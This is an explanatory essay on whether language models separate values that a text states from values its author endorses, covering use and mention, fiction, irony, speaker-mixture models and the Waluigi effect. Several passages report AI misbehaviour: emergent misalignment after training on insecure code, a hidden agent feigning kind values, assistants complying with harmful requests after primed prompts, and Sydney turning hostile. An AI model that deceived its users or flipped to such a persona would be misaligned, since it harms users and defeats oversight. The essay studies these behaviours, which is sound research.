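# Quoted, fictional, ironic and role-played value statements in language model training data

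## How a text can state a value that its author does not hold

Language models learn to continue text by training on very large collections of human writing. Much of that writing states values, meaning claims about what is good, whom to admire, or how people ought to treat one another. Writers do not always believe the values they state. Historians quote tyrants, novelists write speeches for murderers, satirists praise what they despise, and philosophers suppose a claim in order to refute it. Human readers usually distinguish such statements from sincere ones without noticing that they are doing it. Researchers want to know whether language models also make this distinction, because many people now use these models as assistants, and an assistant could in principle adopt any value stated in its training text, whether or not the writer meant it.

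An author's stance is her attitude to a statement in her text. She may endorse, reject, mock, suppose or merely report it. The frame is whatever in or around the text shows that stance, such as quotation marks, a speaker's name, a genre label or a preceding request.

### One sentence in six settings

The sentence "The weak exist to serve the strong" can appear in at least six settings with its words and their dictionary meanings unchanged.

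- A pamphleteer writes: "Sentiment has blinded us to a plain fact. The weak exist to serve the strong, and a state that forgets it will not last." This is plain assertion. The reader goes mostly by what is missing (there is no other speaker, no story, no joke) and by the next clause, which builds on the sentence as if it were true.
- A historian writes: "'The weak exist to serve the strong,' the governor told his officers, and four thousand people died in the mines he ran on that principle." The quotation marks and the named speaker show whose words these are. They do not show what the historian thinks of them. For that the reader has the deaths, since no word in the passage expresses disapproval.
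- A novelist writes: "Lord Harrow did not look up from his plate. 'The weak exist to serve the strong,' he said. 'Take the boy away.'" The reader knows from the cover that the book is a novel, and from "he said" that Harrow is speaking. That Harrow is the villain may take several chapters to come out.
- A columnist, writing about a firm that stopped its cleaners' sick pay in the week it raised its directors' bonuses, remarks: "Quite right too. The weak exist to serve the strong, and the strong need a new boathouse." No word marks the irony. The boathouse gives it away, together with whatever the reader knows about the columnist.
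- A lecturer writes: "Suppose that the weak exist to serve the strong. Then a master who falls ill becomes a servant by nightfall." Here the frame is explicit, but it covers everything up to the point where the lecturer drops the supposition, and she may repeat the sentence bare half a page later.
- A user asks a chatbot to play a warlord in a fantasy game, then asks the warlord what he thinks of the villagers. The reply consists of the sentence and nothing else. The whole frame lies in the user's request, and a person who saw only the reply could not tell it from the pamphlet.

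Grammar does not show whether an author holds the value that a sentence states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that a sentence's content and grammatical mood together do not determine what someone is doing with it. For example, "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat.

The writer's commitment changes from setting to setting. Mitchell Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, divides commitment into three parts: liability, frankness and fidelity. Someone who asserts a claim is liable to be right or wrong depending on whether it is true. She is frank only if she believes it, and fidelity includes giving reasons when challenged and acting as if the claim were true. The pamphleteer takes on all three. The lecturer takes on no liability, and to be frank and faithful she need only intend to find out what follows from the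 claim and reason accordingly. Liability is a slightly awkward fit for value statements, since philosophers dispute whether they are true or false at all, but frankness and fidelity apply easily. For example, if a man asserts the pamphleteer's creed but spends his weekends nursing the sick for free, we might ask whether he meant it.

### Use and mention

Part of the difference between the pamphleteer and the historian is what philosophers have long called the distinction between use and mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the standard illustration. Someone who writes that Jim went to Paris uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man, while someone who writes that "Jim" has three letters mentions the word to talk about the word itself. The same distinction applies to whole statements. Mentioning a statement, as in quotation, only displays it, while using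 it means speaking with its words, which commits the speaker to what they say if she is asserting it. The lecturer uses the sentence as much as the pamphleteer does, but she isn't committed to it because she only supposes it.

W. V. Quine's account of quotation would completely separate the governor's maxim from the historian's own prose, but the account has well-known problems. In a 1940 passage that the encyclopedia entry reproduces, Quine described a quotation as a single sign whose inner parts matter no more than "serifs or syllables". On this account, the name "Cicero" inside quotation marks has as little to do with the man as the verb "let" has to do with the word "letters". But readers understand quotations they have never met before, which would be strange if each were a new, unstructured name. A writer can also use and mention the same words at once. A journalist who reports that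 the governor thought the weak "exist to serve the strong" both quotes his words and uses them to finish her own sentence.

Quotation marks are also optional. Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever (2023), in *Notes to Quotation*, cite Paul Saka's view that in a language without quotation marks, readers would have to tell use from mention purely from context and purpose, and that a language with the marks lets writers flag mention but doesn't require them to. The web page *use and mention* has examples of writers leaving the marks out, taken from newspapers and from John Stuart Mill, who wrote "Snow, and other objects, receive the name white" with no quotation marks around "white".

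People arguing online can repeat a claim they reject without putting it in quotation marks. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) pairs hateful or false statements with replies that rebut them. In one pair, the post calls a Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply begins "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate", with no quotation marks around the claim. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest run of text that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.44 words. Though short, the shared text is often the offending phrase itself, so a filter that searches for such phrases will catch the rebuttal along with the post.

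### Fiction

Lord Harrow's line has quotation marks, like the historian's quotation, but nobody ever said it. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a New York Times report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters about a garden near Dublin in 1916. Both women write almost entirely literally. Shanahan is making assertions, so she commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it, must be able to give evidence for it, and must tell her readers something that is not already obvious. Murdoch has none of these obligations. She has made no mistake if her officer never existed, whereas Shanahan would be mistaken if there had never been a President Nixon.

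Searle explains that Murdoch pretends to assert, as a player of charades pretends to be Nixon, without wishing to fool anyone. Rules of language ordinarily connect words to the world, but conventions shared by author and reader suspend those connections without changing what the words mean. Since the same sentences can appear in fiction or nonfiction, Searle concluded that only the author's intention, and no feature of syntax or meaning, identifies a text as fiction. Other philosophers hold that storytelling is a distinct speech act, an invitation to imagine. Searle argued against an early version of that idea because it would give every word a second, fictional meaning. The disagreement matters little here, because both sides agree that Murdoch does not vouch for her officer.

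Harrow's case adds another layer, because the novelist only pretends to report a speech, while inside the story Harrow means what he says. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), David Lewis separated these layers by proposing that a claim is true in a story if it holds in certain possible worlds. These are the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ least from the actual world (or, in his second version, from the world as the author's community believed it to be). In all those worlds Harrow announces that the weak exist to serve the strong, but nothing in them makes him right. So it can be true in the novel that Harrow holds the creed and false in the novel that the creed is correct, and the novelist's own opinion is a separate matter. A narrator who stated the creed in her own voice would press the reader harder to accept it, although philosophers since Hume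 have noticed that readers accept a story's invented facts, such as the existence of dragons, more readily than its moral claims.

Fiction can still convey values that its author holds. Searle took the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, as a genuine assertion by Tolstoy, and he thought that almost any important work of fiction conveys a serious message that its text never states. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, take up a related point from the literary theorist James Phelan, that readers follow characters as people with their own ends while remaining aware that somebody invented them for a purpose. A novelist can therefore use a novel to argue for or against Harrow's creed, and a reader who discounted every value in every novel would discount Tolstoy's own values as well as Harrow's.

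Searle's remarks on the theatre are the closest match for the chatbot playing a warlord. He treated a play's script as a sort of recipe that actors follow when they pretend. The user's request is like the script, and the chatbot is like the actor. The comparison is limited because Searle's test for fiction is what the author intends, and nobody has settled whether a language model intends anything. The comparison between the request and the script still holds, because both are public.

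### Irony

The columnist has no quotation marks or book cover to show readers that the value she states is not her own. The old textbook account of irony, in which a speaker means the opposite of what she says, fits her badly. She writes that the weak exist to serve the strong, but she isn't trying to tell readers that the strong exist to serve the weak.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in "Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction" (1981), proposed that ironists mention a thought instead of using it. The columnist echoes an opinion that someone (here the directors) holds or might well hold, and shows her contempt for it. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig replied in "On the Pretense Theory of Irony" (1984) that the ironist pretends to be someone foolish enough to say such a thing in earnest, speaking to an audience foolish enough to accept it. Her real audience enjoys seeing through both pretences.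 The echo account therefore treats the columnist's sentence like the historian's, as a quotation but without quotation marks, while the pretence account treats it like the novelist's, as a villain's line but in a text that doesn't introduce the villain.

Long satires support the pretence theory. Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends for several pages that the Irish poor sell their children as food, and it is easier to say what sort of person Swift is impersonating than whose thought he could be echoing for that long. But plenty of pretence, such as charades, is not ironic, so pretence theorists still have to explain where the contempt comes from, while the echo theory already includes it. Green briefly leans towards pretence, suggesting that someone who says "Nice job" to a person who has just dropped a plate of food in his lap may be pretending to pay a compliment while expressing a low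 opinion. A reader of the column would look for people who hold the view under the echo theory, and for the type of person who talks that way under the pretence theory. Both searches start from the suspicion that the columnist cannot mean it, which comes from knowledge of the world.

### Why no written sign could guarantee sincerity

The logician Gottlob Frege observed that ordinary language has no word or sign that serves simply to assert, and he added one to his own notation. Davidson (1997), in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, the Polish translation of his essay "Communication and Convention", explained why adding such a sign to ordinary language would not help writers mark sincere assertions. In his example, an actor in a scene that calls for a fire shouts "Fire!" as convincingly as he can and points out the smoke. Then the theatre really does catch fire, and he shouts the same words at the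 real audience, in vain. Frege's sign would not help him, because he would already have been using it in the scene to imitate a man giving a real warning. Davidson made the same point about lying. A conventional sign that the speaker believes her own words would be worthless, since every liar would use it.

Davidson aimed the argument at Michael Dummett, who held that a general convention governs assertion. Under this convention, hearers take anyone who utters an indicative sentence outside special contexts to be trying to say something true. Some philosophers still side with Dummett. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* summarises a defence by Kotatko, who holds that the act a speaker performs depends on the intention she counts as having in the context, whatever she actually had in mind. Otherwise, he argues, language would lose its public character. Kotatko's difficulty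 is explaining when a convention is in force for a given speaker without appealing to her state of mind. Even if he can, his view makes the context determine which act she performs, and a mark on the page would be at most one part of that context.

The argument rules out any guarantee from a sign that writers can produce themselves, but such a sign can still be useful evidence when labeling text for a language model. People add "just kidding" to jokes more often than to threats, so a program that learns frequencies can use the phrase to help tell them apart, even though some threats include it too. Marks of non-seriousness are probably more reliable than marks of sincerity would be, because a novelist seldom has a reason to hide that her book is a novel, while an actor playing an honest man has good reason to look honest.

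Davidson's argument also allows for labels that come from someone other than the writer. A developer could sort documents before training and attach to each a mark that no outside writer can type, so actors and liars could not use it. But whoever sorts the documents still has to work out what the columnist meant, and the mark is only as reliable as that judgement.

### How a language model acquires its habits

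Developers build a language model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large text corpus. Roland and So trace the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, when a predictor was little more than a table of counts. To estimate how likely "me" is after "Call", one looked up how often it followed "Call" in some collection of text. A modern model instead uses a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to assign a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Training adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. Over a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, it tries to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). In its standard form, the sum weighs every token equally, so Lord Harrow's words count as much as the narrator's, and the words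 inside the historian's quotation marks count as much as those outside. A frame can affect the prediction of a token only if it comes before that token. One that condemns a sentence afterward, as the deaths in the governor's mines do, cannot affect the prediction of that sentence, but it can still affect what the model learns to expect after such a sentence.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The developer may use a few thousand example answers to questions, or legal documents, or computer code. The simplest kind uses the same next-token procedure as pretraining. In another kind, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because fine-tuning starts from everything the model picked up in pretraining, a small dataset can shift behaviour well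 beyond the subjects it covers, which makes fine-tuning useful and somewhat hard to control.

A newly pretrained model has no fixed character and continues whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a quarrel. To turn it into a chatbot, developers format conversations as transcripts between a user and an assistant, then fine-tune the model until the assistant's lines are reliably helpful, polite and within certain rules. The assistant becomes the model's default persona, meaning a character with stable traits whose speech the model produces. On request, the model can also produce the speech of other personas, such as a warlord.

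A workable test of whether a model "holds" a value is what it writes and does as its default persona when no frame calls for anything else. This test doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs. By this test, the warlord's one-line reply shows nothing about the assistant's values. But suppose the game ends, the user asks for help with a letter to an elderly tenant, and the reply advises taking as much money from her as possible. This is a persona flip, a change in which character the model speaks as, either within a conversation or after training. It is also a value inversion, a persona flip in which the new character holds roughly the opposite values to the old one. Most conceivable flips are milder. An assistant that kept talking like a pirate after the game, but was as considerate as ever towards the tenant, would have flipped without inverting its values.

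### Three abilities that need separate tests

Telling stated values from endorsed ones can refer to any of three abilities, and each calls for its own kind of experiment.

Recognising stance is a reading skill, and researchers test it by showing a model a passage and asking whether the author agrees with a statement in it. Gligorić and colleagues ran tests of this type in 2024 and found that the models of the day often mistook rebuttals for the claims they rebutted.

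Representing stance concerns the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text. To test for it, a researcher runs the same sentence through the model in the pamphlet and in the novel, and looks for a consistent difference in that activity. A stronger test alters that difference directly to see whether the output changes. A model could represent stance internally and still answer the examiner's question wrongly.

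The remaining ability is to train on displayed values without adopting them. To test this, a researcher fine-tunes a model on text such as Harrow's collected speeches, with or without a clear frame, and then observes the default persona in settings unrelated to Harrow. A model can interpret the speeches correctly and still adopt their values. It might identify Harrow as a villain whenever asked, yet begin to sound like him when giving careers advice, after training has made a thousand of his sentences more probable. A model that interprets the speeches poorly might also avoid adopting their values, if it learned to produce Harrow's sentences only after the words "Lord Harrow said".

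## How next-word prediction could learn who is speaking and what they endorse

If a model produced Lord Harrow's sentences only after the words "Lord Harrow said", it would have learned something about speakers, even though its training scored only its predictions of the next token. Several researchers have proposed similar explanations for this. Texts differ partly because their authors differ, so a model can predict a text better if it uses the words so far to narrow down what sort of person is producing it.

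### Inferring an author from a few words

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) sets out this idea with an imagined text that promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the text well, a model needs some information about what else a person with this belief is likely to believe.

Andreas describes the origin of a training corpus in three steps. A person has certain beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and puts that intention into words. The corpus keeps only the words, but he claims that models sometimes reconstruct rough, partial versions of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. He also claims that these reconstructions affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what she writes.

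To show how this could work, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors another, and type O authors everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one. The articles the network produced contradicted one another, but each read like the work of a single author. Of these articles, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only type O. A simple classifier identified the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average activity for type A articles, 89% of its output was type A.

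Andreas also reviews a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting the unit to an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints. So a network can learn to infer an author's attitude from text alone. But the encyclopedia's writers always write what they believe, and most reviewers probably do too, so neither experiment shows that a network can separate what an author states from what she endorses.

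### A weighted sum over speakers

The theory has a compact mathematical form. Write x₁ to xₜ₋₁ for the text so far, xₜ for the next token, and s for a possible speaker. Then:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σₛ P(s | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | s, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The left side is the model's predicted probability of the next token, given the text so far. The right side is a sum over all possible speakers. The first factor in each term is the speaker's weight, which is the probability that this speaker is producing the text, given the text so far. The second factor is the probability that this speaker would produce that token next.

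"Speaker" has a broad sense here. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) writes the same formula with an author's hidden state in place of s. That state includes the author's emotions, beliefs and goals, so a columnist being sarcastic and the same columnist in earnest count as two speakers, as do a pamphleteer and a novelist writing Harrow's lines. The paper also explains why training should lead to such a mixture. Minimizing the average of −log p over a corpus also minimizes the gap between the model's predictions and the frequencies with which people continue such texts. With enough representative text and complete training, a model would reproduce the whole mixture of authors.

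The formula follows from the rules of probability, and one can write any set of predictions in this form, so it does not show that a network computes speaker weights and adds up the results. That is an empirical question, and the classifier results Andreas reports are early evidence that some networks do something similar.

The weights change with each new stretch of text. By Bayes' rule, a speaker's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that this speaker would have written that stretch. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to put out a pan of burning oil, and the assistant says to pour water on it, which would spread the fire. Suppose also that only three speakers could be writing the assistant's lines.

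| Speaker | Weight at the start | Chance of giving this bad advice | Weight after one bad reply | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Sarcastic adviser | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Villain | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the starting weights by the chances gives 0.0098, 0.006 and 0.005, which add up to 0.0208. So the model would give the bad advice about 2% of the time. If it does, each product divided by the total is the new weight. The chance that the next reply is also bad then rises to about 30%, and after a second bad reply, the chance of a third is about 55%. Good replies are weaker evidence in the other direction, because sarcastic advisers and villains often give good advice too. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay from 2023, uses this asymmetry to argue that well-behaved characters tend to turn into their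 opposites.

If the user had asked for an example of dangerous kitchen advice to use in a safety quiz, a helpful expert would probably oblige, so her chance of writing the same words would rise to 0.9. If the sarcastic adviser's and the villain's chances stayed the same, her weight after the reply would be about 0.99. Even if both were certain to oblige, her weight would stay at about 0.98. Because all three speakers would readily write the words on request, the words provide almost no evidence of who wrote them.

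The villain wants the user to follow the bad advice, while the sarcastic adviser expects her to see that it is absurd. Yet the bad replies barely change the ratio between their weights, because the two give such advice about equally often. Later text can distinguish them. Suppose the user writes after the second bad reply that her kitchen is on fire. If the chance of an alarmed answer telling her to get out is 0.95 for the expert, 0.9 for the sarcastic adviser and 0.05 for the villain, such an answer raises the sarcastic adviser's weight to about 0.94 and lowers the villain's to about 0.04. So next-word training rewards a model for tracking what speakers endorse only where it affects what they write.

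### Training examples as evidence about a character

In the kitchen example, the conversation changed the weights of the hypotheses while the network stayed fixed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the same reasoning to fine-tuning. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In the formal version, the pretrained network starts with a range of hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each training example pairs an input with an output, and it raises the weight of hypotheses under which the assistant would respond that way. Training still leaves a range of possible assistants, so a conversation can shift the weights further.

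Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, by what those examples imply about the assistant. A programmer who slips security holes into a client's code is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act like an assistant with those traits. If the user asks for insecure code, the same code is consistent with an obliging assistant, and Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which adding such a request prevented the broader misbehaviour. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

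Gradient training, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, only resembles this updating, because nothing in it refers to speakers or evidence, but the resemblance can be close. For example, a network could store a score for each speaker and convert the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. A small training step on a piece of text would then change each score in proportion to the speaker's weight after the text minus her weight before it. For the unrequested bad advice, the differences are −0.51 for the expert, +0.28 for the sarcastic adviser and +0.23 for the villain. For the requested version, every difference is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

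So the step is in the direction Bayes' rule suggests, but its size depends on settings the developer chooses and on how often the example recurs. The step can also change how each speaker talks, which could make the expert more likely to recommend water for burning oil without making any speaker more villainous. A real network also may not store a separate score for each speaker. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view, that fine-tuning simply updates a model's beliefs about its speaker, "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

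Kang and colleagues disagree with Marks and colleagues about how much a conversation can still change the assistant after fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, makes the persona largely independent of context. Marks and colleagues think context still matters, and cite prompts filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, after which the real assistant complies too. Kang and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The tuned models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well, while the pretrained models predicted both about equally well. This shows that tuned models write in a narrower range of voices than people do, but it doesn't measure how easily a conversation can change their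 usual voice. The kitchen assistant, for example, would sound like the same expert in nearly every conversation, but two bad replies would still nearly rule out that expert as the speaker.

### What stands behind the characters

If a model produces the speech of many characters, does it also have a point of view of its own? Andreas thinks his network as a whole clearly has none, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. He sees no reason to expect a single set of beliefs from a model trained on authors who disagree, and he attributes beliefs only to the individual authors it models.

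Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing a chatbot to an improvising performer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. The chatbot keeps each answer consistent with its earlier ones, without choosing an object at the start. If the user gives up and the chatbot names an object, regenerating that answer may produce a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. They call the underlying model, together with the procedure for drawing tokens from it, a simulator.

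The word "simulator" came from online discussions in 2022, where its proponents compared a language model to the laws of physics. Physical laws govern everything people do but have no goals of their own, and a predictor could likewise produce the speech of a murderer and his victim without sharing either one's goals. On this account, a model can play roles even though nothing in it wants to play them. Shanahan and colleagues agree that a pretrained model has no true voice of its own, and say that it is "role-play all the way down". In their view, users who provoke a chatbot into making threats show that the training text included threatening characters, not that the chatbot has a hidden self. Unlike Andreas, they take no position on whether the network represents its characters internally.

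Marks and colleagues leave the question open. They describe several possibilities:

- The network could be like an operating system, which runs the assistant without having goals of its own.
- A simple mechanism could choose between characters. For example, training for user engagement could produce a habit of switching to whichever character keeps the user talking, even if none of the characters cares about engagement.
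- A second humanlike character could be playing the assistant, and might distort the part for its own ends.
- The network could be simulating a whole story, in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupted in a later chapter without ever having planned it.
- The network could be an alien agent that plays the assistant for reasons of its own. Online writers often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask.

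One experiment is a problem for the view that a fine-tuned model only predicts text. Researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model systematically favoured the preferred task, while the pretrained model Anthropic built it from usually gave each outcome about half the probability. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected the text it predicted for the user.

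Marks and colleagues note that most of their pictures are compatible with this result. The alien agent might share the assistant's preferences, for example, or the assistant's traits might leak into other characters. The experiment doesn't contradict Shanahan and colleagues either, since they were writing about pretrained models. But the disagreement affects how much an observer can learn from a model's speech. If there is no actor behind the characters, knowing which speakers have weight would be enough to predict how the model will behave. A hidden actor could endorse kind values in every conversation without holding them, and the weights of the characters it plays would not reveal this.

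### Why the position of a frame matters

A frame can affect only the predictions that come after it, so its position determines what a model can learn from it. If a document begins by saying that it lists dangerous kitchen myths, the advice to pour water on burning oil is much easier to predict and is little evidence that the writer is malicious. Training on the document then does little to make the model predict such advice from a helpful expert in other settings.

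Some developers already frame training texts by putting labels in front of them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a short readable label before each text that gives its content type (such as book, paper, code or web page), language, subject area and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers trained the model to predict both the labels and the texts. After that, they stopped scoring its predictions of the labels but kept the labels in the input, so the model continued to use them to predict the texts.

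A model may still treat a text as fiction when the text opens by claiming to be true. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* discusses a prompt that promises a completely true story and then introduces Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000. The promise is evidence about who is speaking, just like the rest of the text. Honest reporters seldom mention people with an IQ of 9,000, so the description makes bad fiction more likely, and in bad fiction, characters the narrator calls geniuses often make stupid mistakes. Davidson's actor had the same difficulty when he shouted "Fire!", because a sign of sincerity can be part of the performance.

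If the frame comes after the passage, as a closing disclaimer does, the log-probability of the document is the sum of two parts:

log P(passage, disclaimer) = log P(passage) + log P(disclaimer | passage)

When a text gives dangerous advice and then disowns it, training on the advice raises its probability just as much as if no disclaimer followed. Training on the disclaimer teaches the model that a disclaimer often follows such advice. It can also correct the weight the model gives to each possible speaker. If one possible speaker is a safety writer who quotes bad advice to warn against it, the disclaimer shifts weight towards her and away from a villain who means it. A model that learned this well might write the advice and then the warning, but if the output stopped before the warning, the reader would get no benefit from what the model had learned. If a text repeats the advice after the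 disclaimer, the model can use the disclaimer when predicting the repetition.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) describes experiments that put labels at the end of training texts. This gives the model an extra task, which is to predict the label from the text before it. Models learned to predict two-digit quality scores very accurately, but training with these scores did not improve performance on later tasks, whereas training with coarser scores or web addresses did. The scores rated quality rather than stance, but the results suggest that a disclaimer at the end of a text could teach a model to recognise disowned statements.

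A frame may also lie outside the model's window, the stretch of text it can use at once. If a long novel doesn't fit into one window, developers have to split it, and a speech from the twentieth chapter may reach the model without the title page or the scene that showed Harrow to be a villain. The model then has to rely on clues inside the window, such as "he said". This happens less often now, because windows have grown greatly since 2022, when Andreas gave the usual size as a few thousand tokens. Information from other documents can also help, because training stores it in the network. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on examples of this. In the same way, reviews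 that call Harrow a monster could affect how a model handles his name in a chapter that doesn't condemn him.

Two models can predict text almost equally well but differ in how well they identify its source, so average training loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned who is speaking and what they endorse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the effect of adding labels to the start of artificial texts generated by formal grammars. The labels changed the average loss by no more than 0.0005 at any position measured, from the start of a text to its fiftieth token. But they did affect how well the researchers could recover a text's hidden source from the model's internal activity, and the size of this effect depended on the length of the prompt.

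### Whether inferring a speaker amounts to inferring an intention

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised an objection to theories of this kind in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), before Andreas wrote. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning because it is given only the language. Applied to speakers, the objection is that a model might sort texts into types, such as angry reviews and villains' speeches, without representing anything their authors want or believe.

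Andreas accepts that models get no direct evidence of anyone's state of mind. But he argues that intentions leave traces in text, and that a model can learn a hidden cause from its traces, as models learn grammar without seeing sentence diagrams. He asks for evidence that the model's internal activity varies with the author's intention, and that changing this activity changes the output as a change of intention would. The unit that tracked the attitudes of Amazon reviewers passed both tests. He does not claim that the model itself intends anything.

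Shanahan and colleagues avoid the objection because they use role-play to describe behaviour, which doesn't require the model to represent intentions. Their account also predicts less about what happens inside a model. More recent work has studied these internal processes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it asserted but had little effect on which statements it internally marked as true or false. This suggests that the model kept the character's claims separate from its own record of the facts.

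Andreas's reply is convincing where different intentions lead to different text. A reviewer who hates a toaster uses different words from one who loves it, so a model can learn to distinguish them. The objection is stronger for the columnist and the villain, who may write identical sentences without ever revealing their intentions. Andreas warns that a model can infer the wrong hidden cause when several would fit the text. He suggests that annotating even a few documents with what their authors believed and wanted might help, since just tens of annotated examples have greatly improved grammar learning.

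## The argument that a well-behaved character can turn into its opposite

In early 2023, users noticed that a chatbot playing a polite character could suddenly start playing a rude or rebellious one. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong calls this the Waluigi effect and defines it as how easily a prompt can switch a model from one personality to its opposite. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Waluigi is the evil counterpart of the hero Luigi. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, dates the phrase to a Twitter post of 20 February 2023. Ten days later, Cleo Nardo published *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which explains the effect by treating a model's output as a weighted sum over possible speakers.

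Nardo claimed that training a model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. Nardo also presented as a conjecture that a long enough conversation will end with the well-behaved character turning into its opposite and staying that way. The first claim could be true even if the conjecture is false.

### The steps of the argument

Nardo's example is a chatbot called Bob. In the prompt, another character tells Bob that Bob hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. The developer wants a Bob who really hates croissants, but Nardo argues that the prompt also brings in a Bob who secretly loves them.

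Nardo treats a character as a list of traits with a setting for each, such as very polite, slightly liberal and not at all racist. The argument is that defining a trait like politeness or racism takes a lot of information, but reversing its setting takes very little. So once a prompt or a training run has specified the character the developer wants, a few more words are enough to specify its opposite.

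The next premise is that texts are full of reversals. A reader who found Bob's exchange on the first page of a novel might guess that he lives under a tyranny that controls breakfast, lies to the police about croissants, and will lead an uprising by the last chapter. Stories also tend to give their heroes an enemy with the opposite traits, such as Cruella de Vil and the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians*. Nardo extends the point beyond fiction, arguing that if a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, people there have probably been discussing them.

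Good conduct also fits both versions of Bob. A secret croissant lover says everything a croissant hater would say, as long as he thinks the police are listening. But if Bob once declares his love of croissants, he cannot be the hater. Nardo concluded that a model can easily switch to the pretender but cannot easily switch back. The pretender may reveal himself on any turn. Once he does, the model gives the sincere Bob no weight and goes on speaking as the pretender. Nothing a sincere Bob could say would rule out the pretender in the same way. Nardo's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which turned hostile in several published conversations and, according to Nardo, never turned friendly again.

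### How often a fixed mixture can flip

The last step does not follow. A small chance at every turn adds up to near certainty only if the chance does not shrink too fast. Here it shrinks quickly, because each turn in which Bob reveals nothing is slight evidence that he has nothing to reveal.

Suppose that pretenders start with weight w, that a pretender reveals himself with probability r on each turn, and that sincere characters never turn. A model that updates its weights after every turn will then produce the same conversations, equally often, as a model that picks one character at the start and sticks with him. So:

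P(flip by turn n) = w × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

Here w is the chance of having picked a pretender, and (1 − r)ⁿ is the chance that he keeps up the act for n turns. The part in brackets is never more than 1, so the chance of a flip is never more than w, however long the conversation lasts. With 5% pretenders who reveal themselves in 2% of turns, the figures are:

| Turns completed | Conversations that have flipped | Pretenders' weight in the rest | Chance that one of the rest flips on the next turn |
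|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 4.9% | 0.09% | 0.002% |

Several readers raised this objection in the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. One imagined a sincere character who always writes A and a pretender who writes A or B equally often. If the two start out equally likely, each A doubles the odds that the writer is sincere, and the chance that a B has appeared levels off at 50%. Nardo agreed and called the original argument "sloppy".

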